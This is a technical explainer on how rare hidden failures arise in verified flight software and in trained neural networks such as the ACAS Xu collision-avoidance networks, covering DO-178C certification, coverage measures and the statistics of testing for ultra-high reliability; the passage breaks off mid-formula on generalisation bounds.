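# Rare hidden failures in trained models and in verified programs: what the evidence shows for safety-critical systems

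## How a rare failure hides in a program and in a trained model

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can kill or injure people, such as an airliner's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown circuits. Computers have run parts of these systems for decades, mostly with code that engineers wrote by hand. A verified program is handwritten code that engineers have checked against its requirements by review, testing and analysis, and in the strictest cases by mathematical proof. Some newer components instead use a trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure fits to data, and nobody writes its rules down.

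A component, whether a program or a trained model, can pass millions of tests and still be wrong somewhere. A hidden failure is wrong behaviour that is already present in the component but appears only in an edge case, a rare input or combination of conditions that testing has not yet reached. Behaviour is wrong if it violates the specification, which defines exactly what the component must do for every permitted input. The permitted inputs follow from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the designers intend the component to work.

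A hidden failure in a program or a trained model is rare because the input that triggers it is rare, but it happens every time that input occurs. A bearing wears and fails at a moment nobody can predict, whereas code does not wear, and neither does a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent responses.

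Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe ask that a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. This target applies to the aircraft's systems. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate a failure rate for code, so they assign it a design assurance level, which sets how much checking it must pass before it flies. Level A is for components whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety.

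### The 787's 248-day counter

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an order covering every Boeing 787 in the Federal Register (2015). Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter in the generator control units, the computers that manage the aircraft's generators, would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been powered up at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power.

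The FAA gave the period and not the format of the counter, but the arithmetic points strongly to one. Programs often store time as a signed 32-bit integer, which can count up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A counter that goes up by one every hundredth of a second runs out of room after

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days.

On the next tick the stored value typically jumps to −2,147,483,648, and any code that subtracts an earlier time from the current one gives a meaningless result.

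Airlines seldom leave an aircraft switched on for eight months, and a test that simply ran the unit would take just as long to reach the failure. But a reviewer can find the failure by reading the program, because the type of one variable and the rate at which it increases are enough to calculate when it will occur. The remedy was also confined to the control units. The FAA first made operators cut the power at least every 120 days, an hour's work that it priced at $85. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required operators of the 55 affected US-registered aircraft to load new software into all six control units on each one.

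Having four main units gave no protection, because the same counter in each could run out at the same moment (a common-cause failure).

It is hard to tell whether the 787 counter was a coding fault. A programmer may have picked too small a number format, or the requirements may never have stated how long a unit had to run without a restart, in which case the code could have matched its requirements exactly and still failed. Missing requirements are harder to catch than coding errors because code is checked against the requirements that were written down. Code that is correct as written can also fail because of hardware, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory or a sensor delivers a value that the programmer had good reason to think impossible.

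### ACAS Xu: a table and its compressed copy

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that give pilots advisories on how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

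No engineer wrote the rules that connect the two. The designers described the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and had a computer solve it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation for two simplified systems of the same type. Every encounter s and advisory a gets a score Q(s, a), initially zero, which the computer updates repeatedly by the rule

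Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the reward, with penalties for near-collisions and needless alerts. T is the probability that the encounter will become s′ at the next step. The sum is over all s′, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. The discount factor γ makes the process converge. Once the scores have converged, the best advisory in any encounter is the one with the highest score.

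ACAS Xu uses a table with 120 million grid points and five scores at each. A real encounter almost never falls on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They used a ReLU network, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, adds them up, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network replaced the table with about 600,000 fitted numbers, which take up 2.4 megabytes.

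The copy's advisory differed from the table's at only 2.02% of the grid points. But it ran fifty times too slowly, so the team split the job among 45 small networks. Prototypes of that design became a standard test case for research on checking neural networks. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counted equally, that is a difference of about 21 events in nearly 1,500, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the compression made the system worse on average.

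### A wrong region with no wrong line

Training corrects the network only at the grid points. What it does between them depends on how the fitted pieces happen to join up. A made-up case with one input shows how far that can go. Let x run from 0 at one grid point to 1 at the next, and let d(x) be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the best score for a turn. The table calls for a turn at both points, with d = −1. Now take a network with three ReLU units, writing r(z) for the larger of z and 0:

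d(x) = −1 + 20·r(x − 0.4) − 40·r(x − 0.5) + 20·r(x − 0.6).

At x = 0 this gives −1. At x = 1 it gives −1 + 12 − 20 + 8, which is also −1, so it matches the table exactly and the training error is zero. At x = 0.5, d is +1. For every x from 0.45 to 0.55, the output is "clear of conflict", although both neighbouring points call for a turn.

None of the seven numbers in that formula is the mistake. Reducing the first 20 to 5 removes the bump, but it also moves the score at x = 1 from −1 to −10. Julian and his co-authors saw the same effect in their large network when they tried to speed it up by deleting its weakest connections. The advisories changed in scattered places across the map, because a weight in an early layer affects everything after it. A programmer can widen a counter without changing the rest of the program, but a network can't be repaired that way. Bezzecchi and his co-authors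 note that engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call manual reasoning about large networks impossible.

Training seldom produces such a neat spike, and the example proves only that a network can have one despite a perfect score on the grid. Searches of real networks still suggest that the worry is justified. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) examines whole regions of the input space of a simplified vertical system whose network seemed to represent its table well. Of 42,032 searches, 3,957 found an unsafe advisory where a safe one existed. Some of these may be copying errors at grid points, so the count does not measure failures between grid points.

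### Where a trained model's errors come from

The space between grid points is a mild form of the most familiar problem, gaps in the training data, because ACAS Xu's designers could spread their points across the whole operational design domain. A camera system's training data covers only what its cars happened to drive past.

A model can also do well on its training objective without doing what it was built to do. With images, this usually happens because the model learns a shortcut. If nearly all the pedestrians in a set of training pictures are on marked crossings, a model can reduce its error by relying on the painted stripes, and it will do well on test pictures from the same streets. The ACAS Xu networks had a less obvious form of this problem. Their training penalised underrating the best advisory, or overrating the others, more heavily than errors in the opposite direction. This kept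 the ranking right at the grid points but widened the gap between the best score and the runner-up. In use, the system adjusts the scores with small "online costs", for instance to keep a strong turn from ending too early. These adjustments could change which advisory ranked first when the scores came from the table, but they were too small to overcome the wider gap in the networks' scores. With the networks, the system reversed the direction of its advice in 4.35% of simulated encounters, against 2.70% with the table. Retraining with the online costs included reduced the rate to 3.14%.

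Sharp boundaries are a third source of trouble, because a ReLU network is a continuous function and must use much of its capacity to approximate a jump. In the ACAS Xu table, "clear of conflict" carried an extra penalty after a turn advisory if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, and the penalty ended abruptly at the edge of that zone. Julian and colleagues found large errors around the penalized region. When they removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by formula afterwards, the fit improved across the whole table, even at close range, where the penalty had not been the obvious problem. Angles cause a similar difficulty, since −180 and +180 degrees are the same direction but distant numbers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, suspect that this wrap-around caused one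 of the collisions they found in simulation.

Averages hide such errors because most of the table is easy to reproduce. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. Agreement was 92 to 99% where the table's answer was "clear of conflict" but only 57 to 70% where it was a turn. In the 2018 figures for the single large network, agreement on turns was 90 to 94%. Some of the difference may come from the tables. The 2026 set has about 450 million states and the 2018 table had 120 million, so the five networks may have been compared with a table they weren't trained to copy. In both comparisons, though, the errors are concentrated in the encounters where the advice matters.

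### Why anyone trains a model

For many tasks, training is the only way to get a component that works. A one-megapixel colour image is three million numbers, and a specification for recognising pedestrians would have to separate every such array that shows a pedestrian from every one that does not. It would have to cover people in wheelchairs, people carrying mattresses and people half hidden behind a van. Humans can label pictures but cannot write down the rule they are using. Labelled examples therefore replace the specification, but they do not define the correct answer for any other image. Aviation has tasks like this too. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, name perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

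ACAS Xu is unusual because its table gives the right answer at every grid point. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use this property in two simplified stand-ins for ACAS X. They define the operational design domain as a set of input ranges, run the networks at every grid point within it, and store a correction for each wrong answer in a small table. The networks alone were right at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections, the output is right at every point. In operation, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before running the networks, so they never receive an input from between grid points. This method wouldn't work for recognizing pedestrians, because there is no list of all the possible inputs and no table of right answers.

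A complete specification also makes the network optional. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table to under 3 megabytes without changing any advisory, using a decision diagram, a branching structure that merges identical branches. However, the diagram keeps only the winning advisory and drops the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. Because the copies were exact, the team could also test the tables against ten properties that researchers had earlier proposed as sensible behaviour for the networks. Four of the ten failed on at least one of the five tables. The team leaves open whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth.

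## How flight software is certified, and why its checks say little about a network

Most new software on civil aircraft is approved under DO-178C, a standard that an international committee completed in 2011. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it. DO-178C lets developers choose the design and programming language. It consists mainly of objectives, and developers must produce evidence that they have met each one that applies at the software's design assurance level.

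### From a hazard to a line of code

An invented example shows the order of work. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting engine thrust forwards, and software decides when they may deploy.

Certification begins with a safety assessment, before anyone writes code. Engineers list how each aircraft function could fail and grade the consequences. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can make an aircraft uncontrollable, so that failure is graded catastrophic, and software that could cause it on its own is assigned level A. System engineers then write requirements for the whole system, such as that the reversers must never deploy in flight.

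High-level requirements turn this into a task for the software, which must command deployment only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and the aircraft is on the ground. Low-level requirements add the detail programmers need to write the code. They might define "on the ground" as either weight on the landing gear or wheels turning faster than a stated speed. At every step, including the code itself, reviewers compare the new layer with the one above it and record which item came from which. This record, called traceability, lets a reviewer follow a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to its requirement.

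Testers base their tests on the requirements, because a test based on the code would only confirm that the code does what it does. They include abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel speed. Formal proof can replace some of the testing. Engineers then measure structural coverage by recording which parts of the code the tests have run. If a part never ran, the testers may have missed a case, the programmer may have added something sensible that the requirements left out, or the code may have no purpose, in which case the developers must remove it. An unintended function in a program is usually an identifiable piece of code like this.

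| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | none |
| C | 62 | 5 | every statement runs |
| B | 69 | 18 | also, every decision comes out both true and false |
| A | 71 | 30 | also, modified condition/decision coverage |

The biggest increase in assurance is from level D to level C. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw explain in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that assurance may stop at the high-level requirements at level D, while from level C upwards it covers every layer. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, the stricter coverage measure and a check on any machine code the compiler added that matches nothing in the source. The larger difference between levels A and B is in who does the checking, since 30 objectives at level A need someone other than the developer.

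### Four tests out of eight

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, matters for decisions that combine several conditions. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. The reverser logic is "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that there is weight on the landing gear, and C that the wheels are turning. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

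| Test | A | B | C | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can be enough.

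Four tests can also miss a serious error. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected answers, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. But when A is false and C is true, the faulty code deploys the reversers although the pilot has not asked for them. A tester who had shown the effect of A with the wheels turning and no weight on the gear would have found the error. Its detection can therefore depend on which of two equally acceptable sets of tests the tester picks.

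Coverage also records only which code ran, not the values it ran with. Almost any test of the unit would have run the line that advanced the 787's 248-day counter. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says it is arguable whether high coverage ensures that a program is correct, but that high coverage can increase people's confidence in the test results.

### What a level A approval claims

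A level A approval means that the developers met 71 objectives to the authority's satisfaction. DO-178C rules out converting a level into a failure rate, so the approval does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. When engineers calculate the system's safety, they use failure rates for valves and circuit boards but rely on the rigour of the development for software.

How much that rigour improves safety is disputed. Luettig and colleagues credit certification with keeping aviation among the safest forms of transport for decades. But the rest of the industry also contributed to that record, including its redundant hardware, trained crews and cautious manufacturers. Nobody has built the same avionics with and without DO-178C and compared their failures. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that following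 a prescribed process is not enough, and that developers should state explicit claims about a system and give direct evidence for them.

There is a little data on individual levels. In 2003, Andy German of the British company QinetiQ reported on static analysis, which examines code without running it, of avionics software that had already been through the certification process. He found no significant difference in leftover anomalies between level A and level B code. This is weak evidence against MC/DC, because most such anomalies are harmless and the programs did different jobs, but it makes it hard to treat the levels as a scale of measured reliability.

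Without knowing how much each objective contributes to safety, we don't know how much safety is lost when a neural network cannot meet some of them.

### The same checks on a network

The safety assessment carries over best, because a hazard is the same whatever kind of component causes it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical case for the FAA. After touchdown, a network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to it, and other systems use these estimates to steer. Wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the team assumed level A.

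Even here the team had to stretch the definition of a failure condition to include any behaviour of the network that could contribute to a failure higher up in the system, whether or not the network was "faulty". They did this because nobody expects a network to be right every time, so one that gives a wrong answer on an unfamiliar but legitimate image may still be working as expected. Luettig and colleagues similarly point out that even when a network meets a requirement to recognise an object 98% of the time, the safety engineers still have to deal with the other 2%.

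The runway network has a simple high-level requirement, which is to compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's. The low-level requirement in the FAA study is that the training data must include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This is a sensible instruction for collecting images, but no programmer could use it to write the weights, and no reviewer could check whether an individual weight complies with it.

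The code that runs a network poses little difficulty, because it is mostly loops of multiplication and addition that engineers can review and test like any other program. Luettig and colleagues treated it this way in ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies which electrical device someone has plugged into an aircraft computer. They wrote the functions that run the network in ordinary C, subject to DO-178C, and used a script to export the weights as a separate block of data. DO-178C's rules for such data suit a table of engine limits, where a reviewer can compare each number with an approved value, but weights have no approved values. A team can therefore write faultless code and still have traced almost nothing about how the component behaves.

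Structural coverage fails differently, by being too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The only decision in the core of a ReLU network is whether a number is positive. A typical input makes some units positive and others not, so it runs every statement and exercises both outcomes of the decision. Since that decision has only one condition, the same test also satisfies MC/DC.

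The invented three-unit network in the previous section shows how little full MC/DC reveals about a network's errors. All three units are off at x = 0 and on at x = 1, so tests at these two grid points achieve full MC/DC. The network gives the right answer at both points, but the tests miss its error between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55.

The search for unintended functions has no identifiable target in a trained network. In ordinary software, according to the talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour comes from something identifiable, such as specific lines of code. In a trained network it may emerge from the data, when a new input produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Engineers can't find and delete an idle block of weights, because the weights that give the wrong answer for one input also give the right answer for others.

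Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that the conventional process can still work for networks up to level C in selected applications, including one that reads runway signs. Level D is the natural starting point because it needs neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, which a network cannot usefully supply. Engineers can sometimes meet a higher level by combining lower-level components that fail independently. Luettig and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet prove this independence for two networks, which may share training data, design or starting weights.

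### Substitutes for code coverage

If running every line is too easy, testers can count units instead. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Other researchers later proposed stricter versions, including one modelled on MC/DC.

In the three-unit network, the single test x = 1 gives full neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. A stricter tester could require a test for every combination of units that can be on together. There are four, and tests at x = 0, 0.42, 0.58 and 1 cover them all. The scores are −1, −0.6, −0.6 and −1, so the network correctly outputs a turn each time, and the tests miss the failure. Covering every combination is infeasible in a real network. One with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many may be impossible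 to reach.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage in real networks. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found and less natural inputs. Luettig and colleagues likewise conclude that neuron coverage is ineffective, and that exercising neurons does not cover a network's behaviour in the way that exercising lines of code covers a program's. The likely reason is that a branch in a program usually marks a distinction that a person thought important, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air, while a unit switching on need not correspond to any distinction in the requirements.

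Other researchers look at inputs or decisions instead of units. According to Paul and colleagues, Späth and Daw (2024) look for potential unintended behaviour by analysing unseen points within the foreseeable operating conditions. This is closer to the actual problem, because hidden failures can occur at such points, but someone still has to decide the right answer at each one. The designers of ACAS Xu could compute more of the table, whereas a camera image has to be obtained and labelled. CoVerNet, a project at the University of Stuttgart, aims to measure "behavioral coverage", meaning how thoroughly tests have explored a network's decisions.

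There is not yet enough evidence to give any of these measures the role that structural coverage has in DO-178C. That would require evidence that test sets with higher scores find more of the failures that matter, and the neuron-coverage results suggest that they don't.

### Arguing from three properties

The FAA and NASA have supported a different approach, which does not depend on the technology used. A working group reduced the aims of certification to three "overarching properties". *Intent* means that the developers' definition of the system's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from it. *Correctness* means that the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

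DO-178C can be read as one way of establishing all three, with requirements reviews for intent, tests for correctness, and the search for unexplained code for innocuity. An applicant with a network may propose other evidence, in an argument that breaks each property into smaller claims until every claim rests on something concrete, such as a test result. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt that a step holds. The authority has to accept each new argument before anyone can rely on it. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for three public aviation applications, which have some common ground but also differ because of the particular technology and use.

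ADIMA is the most detailed published trial. The system measures the voltage across a light-emitting diode (LED) at a series of currents and works out its colour from the curve. Luettig and colleagues considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. The training and validation data were 1,600 curves, made by measuring 20 LEDs of each of four colours 20 times each. One network classifies the colour. A second, an autoencoder, compresses each curve and then reconstructs it. The system rejects a device if the reconstruction error is large, which suggests that the device is unlike anything in the training data.

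The classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data. When the team gave it motors and empty sockets, it classified every one as an LED colour, mostly with 100% confidence. On artificially aged LEDs, its accuracy was 83.3%. The design includes an autoencoder to catch inputs such as motors and empty sockets, and it did catch them. But it let through a different type of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier confused the two, and neither network could detect the error.

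The argument was useful mainly for identifying missing evidence. The team could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete or that the data represented it properly. They also could not measure whether they had tested enough or guarantee that they had identified every source of unintended behaviour. Their stated aim for the level A version was 100% accuracy to within one in a million, which 1,600 curves could not demonstrate. These gaps remained even though the device only had to tell four colours of light apart in a laboratory, where far fewer unfamiliar inputs are possible than for a camera pointed at a runway.

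In addressing innocuity for the runway system, Paul and colleagues could not identify the parts of a network that no requirement explains. Under their approach, engineers instead list every failure condition of the network component and write a requirement to deal with each, either on the component or on whatever uses its output. If the list is complete, it follows that no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. However, the team acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for systems operating in the real world.

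The study's safeguard against an unfamiliar image is redundancy. Three cameras feed three copies of the perception unit, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would help if one camera were dirty or had a confusing viewing angle, but not if the three networks made the same mistake and agreed. The study's example network learned from simulated images of a single runway. Its test error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, and darkness would affect all three cameras at once.

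## What testing can show about rare failures

Reviewers cannot trace a network's behaviour to its requirements, but testers can still run it many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures. For rare ones, testers would soon need more runs than any test programme could carry out, whether they are testing a network or handwritten code.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time it runs on an independently chosen input. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

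(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is one in 1,000. If the true probability were higher, at least 95% of 3,000-run tests would have produced a failure. This doesn't mean the component has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what else the tester knows about it.

For a component that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of runs. Showing that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one unit. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

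Even a long service record without failures would not show that a system meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours. If the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 30 times the target.

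In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one unit would take 1.14 million years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

Computers can often run tests faster than real time, but this helps only with systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per test. A flight-control program reads its sensors ten or more times a second, so the same reliability target allows it only about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. Testers also have to know the right answer for each input, and working it out can take longer than running the program.

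A reactor's emergency shutdown system is an easier case because it acts only when something else has gone wrong. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never assumed a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 realistic, failure-free test demands would support that figure.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem for flight control, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

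Repairing one fault can introduce another, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts after each repair. This is a bigger problem for a neural network, because retraining can change its output on any input.

### What a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from the other direction, asking how long a component will keep working if it has worked so far. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor starts out treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

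R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. It must already have run for a billion hours to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

The paper acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume an assessor with no prior knowledge, since assessors usually know something about how a component was built. It therefore calculates how confident an assessor would have to be before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the component had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of its examples, the assessor had to start with a 46% chance that it would last that long, so the test raised the figure by only four percentage points.

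A development method's good record is only limited evidence that the next project will meet its reliability target. If the method has met its target in all of n projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it meets the target in the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing the target is still one in twelve.

### Three versions and a vote

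Redundancy is the usual way to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be as high as about 1 in 100.

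A test long enough to show that the versions fail independently would be as impractical as the original test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Experiments on less reliable programs give good reason to doubt that failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every version to handle, as darkness may be for all three runway cameras.

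### 275 million miles

Road deaths are frequent enough to make the sums less hopeless. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, started from the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving vehicles are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred vehicles averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years.

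The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next, and that neither the vehicles nor their surroundings change during the test. It also assumes that the test miles are typical of those the vehicles will later drive. Developers continually update the vehicles' software, which breaks the assumption that the vehicles don't change.

The test is also hard to pass. Vehicles exactly as safe as human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time, and vehicles ten times safer about 74% of the time. If deaths occur, measuring their rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

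### Same arithmetic, different evidence

None of these formulas depends on what is inside the component. For programs and trained networks alike, the randomness comes from the inputs they meet. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a trained model's failure probability as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in operation. The same sum works for a program.

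It also shows why test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in operation. Testing only on sunny days can't limit the failure rate in other weather. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, says that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the inputs in use match the distribution identified during development. The trials must also be independent. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, but 500 images filled by the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 500.

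Statistical tests of programs also need representative inputs. But a reviewer reading the code may be able to see that it handles every speed from 0 to 300 knots the same way, so a few tests can stand for the whole range. With a network, we can infer little from correct answers on two inputs about the inputs between them, as the three-unit example in the first section showed.

A program can also plausibly have no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification built on this possibility. Following a standard gives an assessor some confidence that the software is free of faults, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. If the assessor is justifiably 90% confident, the chance that the software will never fail through a fault of its own is at least 90%, however long it runs. It is still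 unclear how much confidence a given standard justifies, and Rushby proposed experiments to test the theory. The argument does not apply to a camera network that gets 1% of its test images wrong, because that network is known to have faults.

### Starting from a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine test results with other evidence without overstating either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving vehicles. An assessor can seldom justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates, but may be able to justify a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its design target. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

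Write θ for the initial confidence, ε for the target rate and p for the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the theorem gives, to a close approximation,

confidence = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Take p as the human fatality rate from the RAND report and ε as a hundredth of it. The miles needed for 95% confidence are then:

| Confidence before road testing that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
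|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The assessor in the last row starts at 95% and so has the desired conclusion before the vehicle moves. That conclusion is only as sound as the evidence for the initial 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers could build without machine learning and verify conventionally. Much of the confidence in the vehicle would then come from the code around the network that drives it.

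A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, assuming 90% initial confidence and a lowest credible failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The full theorem requires a lowest credible rate, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this one as an illustration. After a death, the least favourable belief puts every good vehicle at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not a good one.

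Showing that an aviation system fails at most once per billion hours would still take about 750 million hours of testing, even starting with 90% confidence that the system meets a design goal 100 times stricter. The method can use prior evidence but cannot make up for a lack of it.

Testing for rare failures also requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can override a vehicle's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log may record a failure but not which kind it was. They found that even a cautious reading of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better logging only partly solves this, because an intervention changes what happens next. If the vehicle brakes and nobody is hurt,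 analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

### Bounds on the average error

Machine-learning theory has its own kind of guarantee, the generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a trained model's average error can be on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest counts the different networks that training could have produced. If there are N of them and the training set has n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on new data exceeds the training error by no more than

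√[ln(N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n].

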